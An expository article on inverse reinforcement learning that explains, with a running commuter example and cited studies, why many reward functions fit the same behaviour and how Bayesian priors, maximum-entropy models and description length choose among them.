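# Prior choice and simplicity biases when inferring human reward functions from behaviour

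## What does it take to infer a reward function from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, representing how much a person wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the starting point is instead a record of what people did, such as the routes drivers took through a city or the treatments doctors chose for their patients.

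Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour for control systems in 1964, and economists have worked on another since the 1980s. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem the form that computer scientists now use. They also identified its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. This ambiguity remains even if the person is observed for longer or never makes mistakes. Choosing a single reward function therefore requires an assumption from outside the behaviour, such as a prior probability over reward functions or a preference for explanations with short descriptions.

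### A commuter with two routes

Most work on IRL models the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the person got there.

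For example, a commuter named Ana walks from home to the office each morning. At home she can either climb the hill street to a café or follow the river path straight to the office. At the café her only action is to drink a coffee and walk on to the office, where the process ends. The climb is unpleasant and has a reward of −1, the river path is pleasant and has a reward of 6, and the coffee has a reward of 10. The discount factor is 0.9.

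A policy specifies what Ana does in every state, or how likely she is to take each action. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward she can expect from following it. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. The river path has a value of 6. The hill street has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the best policy is to climb the hill. Regret is how much reward a person loses by following some policy instead of the best one. If Ana walked by the river every morning, her regret would be 2.

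Between the reward function and the policy stands a planner, the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfect planner always picks the action with the highest value. As a model of people this is brittle, because a single walk by the river would then prove that Ana does not have the rewards above. A common replacement is the Boltzmann-rational planner, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

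P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to the person in state s, and β is the rationality parameter. With β = 1, Ana climbs the hill with probability e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶), which is about 0.88. The probability rises above 0.99 with β = 3 and falls to 0.55 with β = 0.1. Mistakes that lose more value are rarer. If the river path had a value of 3 instead of 6, Ana at β = 1 would take it on fewer than one morning in a hundred.

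### Why infer a reward at all?

A programmer who only wants to reproduce Ana's behaviour can train a system to predict her action from her state, without inferring what she wants. This is called imitation learning, and it copies her mistakes too. A faithful copy of the Boltzmann-rational Ana takes the river path on 12 mornings in 100 and has an average regret of about 0.24. A system that had her reward function could climb the hill every time and so do better by her own standards than she does.

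A copy of a person's behaviour also doesn't specify what to do in a situation that the person never faced. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the work in economics and machine learning, describes an experiment from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). The experimenters disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to walk from demonstrations. An ant trained by imitation failed completely, but one that could optimise a suitably inferred reward in its new body learned to crawl.

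Economists also infer preferences to predict how people would behave under policies that have not been tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that a summary of past sales cannot show what a cut would do. As Rawat and Rust recount, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

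Another reason, given by Ng and Russell, is that a reward function often describes behaviour far more briefly than a policy does. For example, a single preference for coffee can explain what Ana does in every town she visits.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Suppose now that an observer knows the street map and the discount factor, knows that Ana plans perfectly, and sees her climb the hill every morning. The observer does not know her three rewards: x for the hill, y for the river path and z for the coffee. All that her behaviour establishes is that

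x + 0.9z ≥ y.

The triples of numbers that satisfy this inequality make up the feasible set, the set of all reward functions consistent with a given policy under an assumed planner. It fills half of a three-dimensional space. It contains Ana's true rewards (−1, 6, 10), but also (5, 0, 0), the rewards of somebody who loves only hills, and (0, 0, 0), the rewards of somebody who wants nothing. The all-zero reward fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy" and proposed removing it by choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. This heuristic is a preference among explanations that does not come from the behaviour itself.

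Doubling all three rewards doesn't change which route is better. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best either, if the process runs for ever, because the value of every policy shifts by the same amount. But Ana's process ends at the office, and the hill route takes two steps while the river path takes one, so adding a constant can change which route is better. For example, subtracting 3 from every reward gives the hill route a value of −4 + 0.9 × 7 = 2.3 and the river path a value of 3, which makes the river path the better route.

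A much larger family of changes leaves the best policy alone in every case. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (a "potential") and alter the rewards as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state to which the action leads. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this operation, potential shaping, preserves the optimal policies. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential added on entering a state is subtracted at the next step, so over a whole trajectory only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every policy. The potential must be zero at a state where the process ends, because no next step subtracts it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the converse, that apart from rescaling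 and shifting by a constant, potential shaping is the only change of reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies whatever the environment and the original rewards.

If the café has a potential of 10, and home and the office each have a potential of 0, Ana's reward for the hill street becomes −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8. Her reward for the coffee becomes 10 + 0 − 10 = 0.

| | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
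|---|---|---|
| Climbing the hill street | −1 | 8 |
| Taking the river path | 6 | 6 |
| Drinking coffee and walking on | 10 | 0 |
| Value of the hill street from home | 8 | 8 |
| Value of the river path from home | 6 | 6 |

Under R, Ana puts up with the hill to get the coffee. Under R′, she loves the hill and is indifferent to the coffee. The two reward functions give opposite descriptions of her, but both produce the same walk to work every day.

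Ana's mistakes help the observer somewhat in narrowing down her reward function. If the observer knows that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and sees her climb the hill on 88 mornings in 100, then x + 0.9z − y must equal 2, and the feasible set shrinks from half the space to a plane within it. The all-zero reward is ruled out, since it would lead Ana to take each route half the time. Rescaling is ruled out too, but only if the observer knows β, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities. Potential shaping cannot be ruled out, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that Boltzmann-rational behaviour fixes the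 reward function except for shaping and, where an action can have several outcomes, moving reward from one outcome to another while keeping the average the same. All this assumes that the observer has the right planner, and the ambiguity grows when the planner is uncertain too.

Under Bayes' rule, behavioural data can't change the relative probability of two reward functions that predict the same behaviour. The rule multiplies the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the data, by the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. After rescaling so that the results for all hypotheses add up to one, the product is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data. Suppose an observer thinks it equally probable that Ana has the rewards R and that she is indifferent between the routes, and then sees her climb the hill three mornings running. The likelihoods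 are 0.88³, or about 0.68, and 0.5³ = 0.125, so the posterior probability of R is about 0.85. But R and R′ have equal likelihoods however many mornings the observer watches. If the observer initially thought a love of coffee nine times as probable as a love of hills, the ratio is still nine to one afterwards, and it comes entirely from the prior.

### When the difference matters

If the environment doesn't change, none of this matters to someone who only wants good decisions, because the same route is optimal under R, R′ and every other shaped version. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) builds a method on this observation. Its algorithm may never find the expert's reward function, but it finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert's under that unknown reward.

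Suppose the café closes and the city extends the hill street straight to the office. Under the original rewards, the hill street now has a value of −1 and the river path a value of 6, so Ana should walk by the river. Although both reward functions fitted her past behaviour perfectly, an observer who had settled on R′ would assign a reward of 8 to climbing the hill and send her that way, at a regret of 7.

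Fu and colleagues traced the failure to how the learner stores the reward. The 8 includes the café's potential, which is correct only while the hill street leads to the café. A shaped reward written out for every possible transition would carry over to the new map, because the shaping formula takes the next state s′ into account and gives −1 + 0 − 0 = −1 for the new journey, the correct figure. But the observer never saw anybody walk from home over the hill to the office, so the record doesn't determine a number for that transition. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if rewards may depend on the next state, a large class of data leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds to actions differently from the old one. The ambiguity therefore does the most damage when predicting or advising a person in new circumstances, which is also the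 use that most needs a reward function.

### The same problem in economics

Economists arrived at the same model from different assumptions. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options while considering the future, and economists use them to estimate preferences from those choices. The main difference is how they explain randomness. In the economists' version, Ana makes no mistakes, but her choices look random because each morning she has reasons the observer cannot see, such as a sore knee or a friend to meet by the river. The model represents these reasons by adding a random shock to the reward of each option. If the shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form, with the spread of the shocks equal to 1/β.

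Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and a standard form of IRL, in which the person gets a bonus for varying their choices, lead to identical equations. No record of states and actions can tell them apart. (Both differ slightly from the formula given earlier, because the value of an action now allows for randomness in later choices as well. For Ana this makes no difference, as she has only one thing to do at the café.)

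Economists call this ambiguity the identification problem. Rawat and Rust credit several papers, including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), with showing that it has no solution without further restrictions. When the environment and the discount factor are known, a problem with S states and A actions in each has S × A unknown rewards. Behaviour provides only S × (A − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities of the actions in each state add up to one. This leaves one number per state undetermined, which is exactly what a potential function contains. Ana's case has three unknown rewards and one informative probability, so two numbers remain free, the potentials of home and the café. Magnac and Thesmar proved that, within the economists' model, there is essentially no other source of ambiguity.

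Rawat and Rust also give an example in which a perfect fit tells us little. They set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. With β = 1, this gives −0.13 for Ana's hill street, −2.13 for the river path and 0 for the coffee. These rewards reproduce her behaviour exactly because they only restate her choice probabilities. After the café closes, the hill street still has the higher reward, just as a copy of her habits would still take her that way. Economists usually make the answer unique by fixing the reward of one action in each state in advance, but a wrong value fits the observed choices just as well as the right one.

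### Route choice in Google Maps

The method can still be useful. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred travellers' preferences among routes. Their MDP has about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and its actions are the turns from one stretch to the next. They trained a reward model with 360 million parameters on 110 million trips and compared it with a hand-made rule that picks the fastest route after adding penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of trips in which the recommended route matched the traveller's entire route rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they could test only in some regions, the relative gain was 24.1%.

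The work also shows in practice why a reward function is more convenient than a policy. A route-finding policy has to specify a turn at every junction for every possible destination, whereas a reward function needs only one number for each turn. A standard search algorithm can then find the best route to any destination, including places nobody in the data travelled to.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many reward functions can lead to the same routes, and that every method has to impose some extra constraint to settle on one. The ambiguity does little harm here. Their model does not discount, so shaping adds the same amount, the potential of the destination minus that of the origin, to every route between the same two points, and their ranking cannot change. This also means that we cannot tell from a route-matching score whether the model has recovered the travellers'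 real preferences or a shaped version of them, so the gains are much stronger evidence for the recommended routes than for the inferred rewards.

One of those numbers is the reward for a gated stretch of road in Nottingham. The map data wrongly marked the road as private because of the gate, which is never closed, and the hand-made rule sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch. The resulting recommendation was right, but the reward only cancels the map error and is not evidence that drivers prefer roads with gates. Barnes and colleagues expect more cases in which the learned rewards fail to reflect travellers' real preferences, even after their efforts to remove noisy and poorly chosen routes from the data.

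## How does a Bayesian prior choose among rewards, and can a prior be neutral?

In Bayesian IRL, the observer assigns a probability to every candidate reward function instead of settling on one. These probabilities start as a prior, and Bayes' rule updates them as the observer sees more behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the approach, on the grounds that a typical record of behaviour contains too little information to identify one reward function.

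### From choices to probabilities

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to collect as much reward as possible, and that her policy stays the same over time. Given a reward function, her choices are then independent of one another, and the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Each choice follows the Boltzmann formula. If D is a record in which the person took action aᵢ in state sᵢ, the posterior probability of a reward function R is

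P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ [ exp(β Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ exp(β Q(sᵢ, a′)) ]

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", P(R) is the prior, and the observer calculates the values Q as if R were the true reward function. Unlike Ng and Russell's original method for small problems, this approach allows the record to be incomplete and to contain mistakes.

The denominators in the likelihood also depend on the reward function R. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior folds them into a single constant, though later work keeps them. Taken literally, the formula would make a reward function more probable if 1 were added to every reward, even in a process that runs forever, where the addition does not change behaviour.

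### Three hypotheses about lunch

Ana, the commuter from the previous section, buys lunch at a canteen that offers soup and salad. An observer wants to know how much more reward she gets from soup than from salad, and considers three possible differences: +1, 0 and −1. With β = 1, she would choose soup with probability 0.73, 0.50 or 0.27 respectively. Over four days she has soup three times and salad once. If the difference is +1, the probability of these four choices is 0.73³ × 0.27, or about 0.105.

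The table shows the posterior for two observers. One starts with equal priors. The other thinks most people don't care much what they have for lunch, and starts with priors of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Soup minus salad | Probability of the record | Posterior from equal priors | Posterior from priors of 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.105 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

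Both observers now think it more likely than before that Ana likes soup, but they still disagree about the most probable explanation. For the first observer, it is that she likes soup and had salad once by mistake, while for the second it is that all four lunches were due to chance.

### Acting on a posterior

Suppose each observer now has to order lunch for Ana. The three reward functions in the posterior lead to different choices, so the observer needs a way to combine them. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the highest expected reward is the one optimal for the posterior mean, which is the average of the reward functions weighted by their posterior probabilities.

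The proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. Each state's weight is the expected number of times the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. These weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards, so the policy's average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. An observer can therefore average the reward functions first and plan once, instead of comparing policies under each one separately.

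The first observer's mean difference is 0.58 − 0.08 = 0.50, and the second's is 0.17 − 0.02 = 0.15, so both would order soup. If soup meant a longer queue that reduced Ana's reward by 0.3 units, the first observer would still order it, but the second would switch to salad.

Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for many ways of measuring loss across states, but their argument covers only those that add the losses up. An observer who cares most about the worst state, or about avoiding rare disasters, may prefer another policy. They also advise against using only the most probable reward function, because the posterior usually has several separate peaks and the highest one may represent the rest badly.

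### Priors for different tasks

When an observer knows nothing else, Ramachandran and Amir suggest treating the rewards of different states as independent draws from the same distribution. The shape of that distribution then depends on the task:

- A uniform prior, in which every reward between −R_max and R_max is equally probable, is for an observer with no opinion. Without a maximum, the observer can give every real number the same weight, although such weights don't add up to a finite total.
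- A Gaussian or Laplacian prior peaks at zero, and suits problems in which most states have negligible rewards. (A preference for few non-zero rewards is close to a preference for short descriptions, which the next section takes up.)
- A Beta prior, here with peaks at both ends of the range, suits planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and most others have low ones.

They also found that Ng and Russell's algorithm, which has no explicit prior, gives the same answer as picking the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, if the observer knows the person's whole policy and that policy is optimal. The algorithm's heuristic of sharply separating the observed policy from its rivals, together with its penalty on large rewards, therefore acts as an implicit prior.

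In their main test, Ramachandran and Amir generated random environments with between 10 and 1,000 states and drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution. The experts were two imperfect programs. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL with a uniform prior came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and produced better policies, even though its prior did not match the Gaussian that generated the rewards.

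In a second test, the programs explored dungeons, collecting treasure and avoiding guards. Dungeon states that differ in only one detail often have similar rewards. For instance, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the explorer has the treasure. Ramachandran and Amir encoded this background knowledge in an "Ising" prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, which links the rewards of neighbouring states. It recovered the rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

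### What more data can change

For any two reward functions, Bayes' rule says that

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of likelihoods.

Each new observation multiplies the ratio of likelihoods by another factor. If two reward functions predict different behaviour in the states the observer sees, and one of them is true, these factors favour the true one on average and the ratio grows exponentially. Suppose Ana keeps having soup three times out of four. After 40 lunches, the observer who started with equal priors gives a probability of 0.99 to a difference of +1, and the observer who started at 0.1 gives it 0.96, so their initial disagreement has almost disappeared. Only a prior of exactly zero would stay the same whatever the observer saw, because no factor can raise it.

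When two reward functions predict the same behaviour, each observation multiplies the odds between them by exactly 1, which is why the odds between R and R′ in the previous section never changed.

Ana's walk to work shows how much depends on the prior. With β = 1, even unlimited data only narrow her rewards to the plane x + 0.9z − y = 2, where x, y and z are her rewards for the hill, the river path and the coffee. If the priors are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, the posterior mean is the point on the plane nearest to zero, about (0.71, −0.71, 0.64). This estimate implies that Ana mildly likes the hill and the coffee and mildly dislikes the river path, but her true rewards are (−1, 6, 10).

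A second observer knows that people tend to dislike climbing and to like riverside walks and coffee, and centres the same Gaussian priors on (−2, 2, 4). This observer's posterior mean is about (−1.15, 1.15, 4.77). Both reward functions fit the record perfectly. But after the café closes, the first observer sends Ana over the hill, which gives a regret of 7, and the second correctly sends her by the river. To correct the first observer, Ana would have to make choices on the new map, where the two reward functions predict different behaviour.

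### Is a uniform prior neutral?

A uniform prior over rewards is not neutral about behaviour, though an observer without background knowledge might choose it to avoid favouring anything. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) proved that treating all rewards within fixed bounds as equally probable makes some policies more probable than others before the observer has seen any behaviour.

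The proof uses an environment with two states, which we can picture as a village and a city. A patient person, with a discount factor close to 1, lives in the village, where there is one kind of work. She can stay or move permanently to the city, where she can choose between two kinds of work. The observer knows nothing about how much she would like each of the three jobs, so gives each job's reward an independent uniform prior between −1 and 1. The reward for the move itself hardly matters over a long life.

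Each of the three jobs is then equally likely to be the best. She stays only if the village job is best, so the prior gives a probability of 1/3 to staying and 2/3 to moving. A policy also specifies which job she would take if she were in the city, so there are four policies. The two in which she stays have a probability of 1/6 each, and the two in which she moves have 1/3 each. A prior that was neutral about policies would give each 1/4.

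The same thing happens with noisy choices. In the canteen, Ana's probability of choosing soup depends only on the difference between two rewards. If both have uniform priors between −1 and 1, many pairs of rewards have a difference near 0 and very few have a difference near 2. Lazzati and Metelli measured the set of pairs that fits each choice probability. Its length is 2 for somebody who chooses each option half the time and about 1.31 for somebody who chooses them in a ratio of one to two. The bounds on the rewards also limit how strong a preference can be. With β = 1, they rule out anybody who chooses soup more than 88% of the time, because that would take a difference greater than 2.

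It isn't obvious that a prior should treat policies equally. If the city had nine kinds of work, the uniform prior on rewards would give moving a probability of 9/10, while a prior that treated every policy alike would still give it 1/2. For a real person, 9/10 seems the more sensible guess, because she has more chances of finding a job she loves in the city. The 1/2 depends on how policies are counted, and an observer can change the count by describing the same options more finely. Lazzati and Metelli also show that if the environment itself is random, with every pattern of transitions equally probable, the bias of the uniform prior averages out for a perfect planner but not for noisy planners.

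Doing without a prior doesn't avoid the difficulty. An observer could choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the feasible set of reward functions, but Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which unbounded rewards make that regret infinite for every policy. The observer then has to limit the rewards somehow, and those limits partly serve as a prior.

### A prior that treats policies equally

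Lazzati and Metelli remove the bias by limiting state values and action shortfalls instead of rewards, and spreading the prior evenly over all reward functions that respect the limits. State values are calculated under the best policy, and an action's shortfall is the value the person loses by taking it instead of the best action. A reward function determines these values and shortfalls, and together they determine the reward function. For a perfect planner, Lazzati and Metelli also adjust the limit on values for each policy, because the same range of values corresponds to a larger volume of rewards under some policies than under others. Every deterministic policy then has the same prior weight. For noisy planners, all policies that give each action at least some minimum probability have the same prior weight.

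Even this prior is neutral only in a particular sense. In the canteen, it spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the odds that Ana chooses soup, rather than over the probability itself. It also depends on the environment and the assumed planner, and Lazzati and Metelli note that a prior unbiased in one environment may be biased in another. This would be strange for a belief about a person, since what Ana wants presumably doesn't change when the city's street layout does. Lazzati and Metelli present the prior as a mathematical tool for averaging over rewards and do not claim that people's rewards follow it.

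By the same reasoning as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, an observer who uses such a prior needs only the average reward function in the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli derived it exactly for three models of behaviour. After harmless rescaling, the results are:

| Model of behaviour | Average reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 if the person takes a in s, 0 if she takes another action |
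| Planner with a bonus for varied choices | log π(a given s) |
| Boltzmann-rational planner | log [π(a given s) / highest π in s] |

Here π(a given s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. The formula for a perfect planner applies to states that the person visits. In other states, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm gives every action the same reward.

The formulas are so short because of potential shaping. Every reward function in the feasible set is the sum of a shaping term, which depends on the values of the states, and the shortfalls, which the behaviour reveals. The prior is symmetric between positive and negative values, so the shaping terms cancel in the average and only the shortfalls remain. For the Boltzmann-rational Ana, the average reward is 0 for the hill street, −2 for the river path and 0 for the coffee. The observer had no reason to credit the coffee rather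 than the climb, and the average assigns the whole difference in reward to the choice of route.

Lazzati and Metelli proved that, in the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the average reward is also optimal for the person's true reward, as long as the observer has the right model of behaviour. This guarantee does not extend to new environments. After the café closes, all three formulas still put the hill above the river, and Ana loses 7. Rawat and Rust used the formula in the second row as an example of a reward that merely restates behaviour, as a later section discusses. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had already shown that this reward can fail in new environments, but defend it because it minimises the average error when the observer has no further information.

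Their simulations show how such an observer behaves. On a 10 by 10 grid, an expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new environment, the four direction keys worked in reverse. The policy planned from the average reward tried to repeat the expert's action in each square the expert had visited. It closely resembled a policy designed only to imitate the expert, except that it gave all visited squares equal importance. The noisy models gave similar results. The simulations compared the policy with an imitator, not with the best policy for a known reward, so they don't measure how often the method gets a person's wishes right. They do suggest that an observer with no preference among rewards mostly imitates the expert.

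### Neutrality about behaviour

The most widely used appeal to neutrality in IRL concerns behaviour, not rewards. Under the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, one chooses the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with what one knows. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied this principle to drivers' routes in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

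They describe each route by its features, such as the number of miles on motorways and the number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of these. Their model must reproduce the average features of the routes that drivers actually took. Many distributions over routes do so, and the principle selects the one with the highest entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, as on a road network, this distribution takes a familiar form:

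P(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route)

Two routes with equal rewards have equal probabilities. The remaining step is to find the weights that make the observed routes most probable.

The maximum-entropy model resembles the Boltzmann model, but it applies the exponential to whole routes instead of to one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. The road forks at A into the first route and a branch that later forks into the second and third. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/3. A driver who follows the Boltzmann formula at every junction takes each branch at A half the time, so the first route has a 50% probability and the others have 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues object that such a model makes a route less probable merely because it has more forks, and that the routes' probabilities can differ in the opposite direction. But the Boltzmann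 model is also neutral, between equally good actions at each junction, and we would need data to tell which kind of neutrality describes drivers better.

Ziebart and colleagues had GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They fitted several models to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. On average, the maximum-entropy model's most probable route overlapped with the driver's real route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route. The difference between the first two was statistically significant but small. Switching from the junction-by-junction model's kind of neutrality to the maximum-entropy model's accounted for only about a quarter of the total improvement over the fastest-route rule.

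The method offers no neutral choice among rewards. It returns one set of weights with no measure of their uncertainty, and if two features always occur together, the data cannot show how much each contributes to the reward. The list of features is also a strong assumption. Ziebart and colleagues used 22, covering road types, speeds, lanes and turns. Leaving out a driver's taste for river views has the same effect as giving it a prior probability of zero.

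### Computing the posterior

Nobody can write down the posterior over rewards exactly, except in a few special cases. Ramachandran and Amir approximated it by sampling with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, accepting or rejecting each step so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited reward functions then approximates the posterior mean. Most of the computing time goes to finding Q for each new reward function, which means solving a planning problem. PolicyWalk saves work by keeping the current best policy and updating it only when a step makes another policy better, but it still becomes slow in large environments.

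Newer algorithms turn the calculation round by searching over values instead of rewards. Getting from rewards to values takes planning, but getting from values to rewards takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

For example, if the hill street has a value of 8 and the coffee a value of 10, the reward for the hill street must be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1.

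In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with variational inference, which fits a distribution instead of drawing samples. Their method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to output a Gaussian distribution over the values of all actions. The training objective favours networks that make the demonstrations probable and penalises those that imply a distribution over rewards far from the prior. The method approximates the value of the best of several uncertain actions and the probability of a choice when the action values are uncertain, because neither has an exact formula.

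The first test used 100 random 8-by-8 grids. The learner received five demonstrations of at most five steps each from a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 2. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained a square's true reward 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a slow but accurate sampling method and 52.1% for AVRIL, a variational method from 2021. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, planning for the posterior mean scored 70.8 with QVIRL, 75.4 with the sampler and −22.2 with AVRIL.

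These figures measure how accurately the algorithm computes a posterior, not whether the prior was good. The experimenters drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of −1 and gave the learner that same distribution as its prior, along with the correct β. Nobody can give a learner the true distribution and β when it is inferring a person's rewards.

QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from screen pixels, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done. From 20 demonstrations by a trained program, it averaged 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that does not estimate uncertainty about the reward as QVIRL does, scored slightly higher, at 20.0 and 740.

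The priors behind these results were far from neutral. For Atari, Bajgar and colleagues assumed that similar screens have similar rewards. They defined similarity by a mixture of small image patches, motion between frames, overall layout and raw pixels, and set the proportions by hand for each game. Each screen has 84 by 84 pixels, and with a prior that treated every screen separately, the learner would learn almost nothing about screens it had not yet seen. They set the initial spread of the prior to 50 in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and to 1 in a motorway-driving task, to roughly match the size of the rewards in each.

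Unlike a single best guess, a posterior also provides a measure of risk. In a small example, the same researchers told the learner every reward on a grid except that of one square, for which the prior had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. A single demonstration did not settle whether it was better to cross the square or walk around it. When the learner planned using the posterior mean, it crossed the square, because crossing had a value of 8.0 and the detour had a value of 5.2. When it subtracted two standard deviations from the mean reward, the value of crossing fell to 2.7, so the learner went around.

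### Choosing what to watch

An observer who can ask for particular demonstrations can reduce uncertainty faster than one who waits for them. In active IRL, the learner picks a starting state and the expert shows what to do from there. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the state whose demonstration should reduce the learner's uncertainty most, on average over the current posterior. One version of their method targets uncertainty about the reward function, and another targets uncertainty about the regret of the learner's policy. These versions can favour different demonstrations. If the learner already knows that a route is worse than the alternative, finding out exactly how bad it is would improve its estimate of the reward but not its decisions.

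One test environment contains a "jail", a square that the agent can never leave. With an earlier method, by Kweon and colleagues (2023), the learner requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert acts at random there, and the learner repeatedly requested demonstrations from the jail without learning anything useful. Every candidate reward function predicts the same random behaviour there, so no demonstration from the jail can change their relative probabilities. Both versions of the new method learned the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. The prior in this test was uniform between −100 and 0 for the reward of each of three kinds of obstacle (mud, water and lava), and the learner knew all the other rewards.

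In the other tests, every square had its own unknown reward, and the learner's prior was again the distribution that had generated the true rewards. On a 10-by-10 grid with only two starting points, a version that gave more weight to the squares its policy would visit reached zero regret by the 50th query. On a smaller grid where the expert could start anywhere, the new methods did about as well as the best earlier one, which queries the expert where the current policy risks the largest regret.

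Bajgar and colleagues also proved that the regret-based method needs a finite expected number of demonstrations to find a policy whose regret is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. This was the first such guarantee for active IRL with experts who make mistakes. The bound is extremely loose. For a grid of 100 squares with five actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9, a regret limit of 0.1 and a probability of 90%, the formula gives about nine trillion demonstrations, whereas the weighted version met that limit and probability on the 10-by-10 grid within 50. The 90% is a probability under the learner's own posterior, so if the prior gives very little weight to rewards like the person's real ones, a policy can meet the 90% requirement and still have a large regret.

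## How does description length act as a prior, and when does it match Bayes?

The description length of a reward function is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed code. An observer who prefers short descriptions can turn this preference into a prior by giving a reward function with an n-bit description a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. From 1978 onwards, the statistician Jorma Rissanen developed the same preference into a general method of inference, the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Its premise is that any regularity in data can be used to shorten their description, so the best explanation is the one that compresses the data most.

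### Measuring simplicity

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third is irregular but contains about four times as many 0s as 1s, so a code that exploits this imbalance needs only about 7,200 bits.

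The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it. For example, the rule "10 for every café and 0 for everything else" is short no matter how many cafés there are, while a table of unrelated rewards for a thousand streets must list a thousand numbers.

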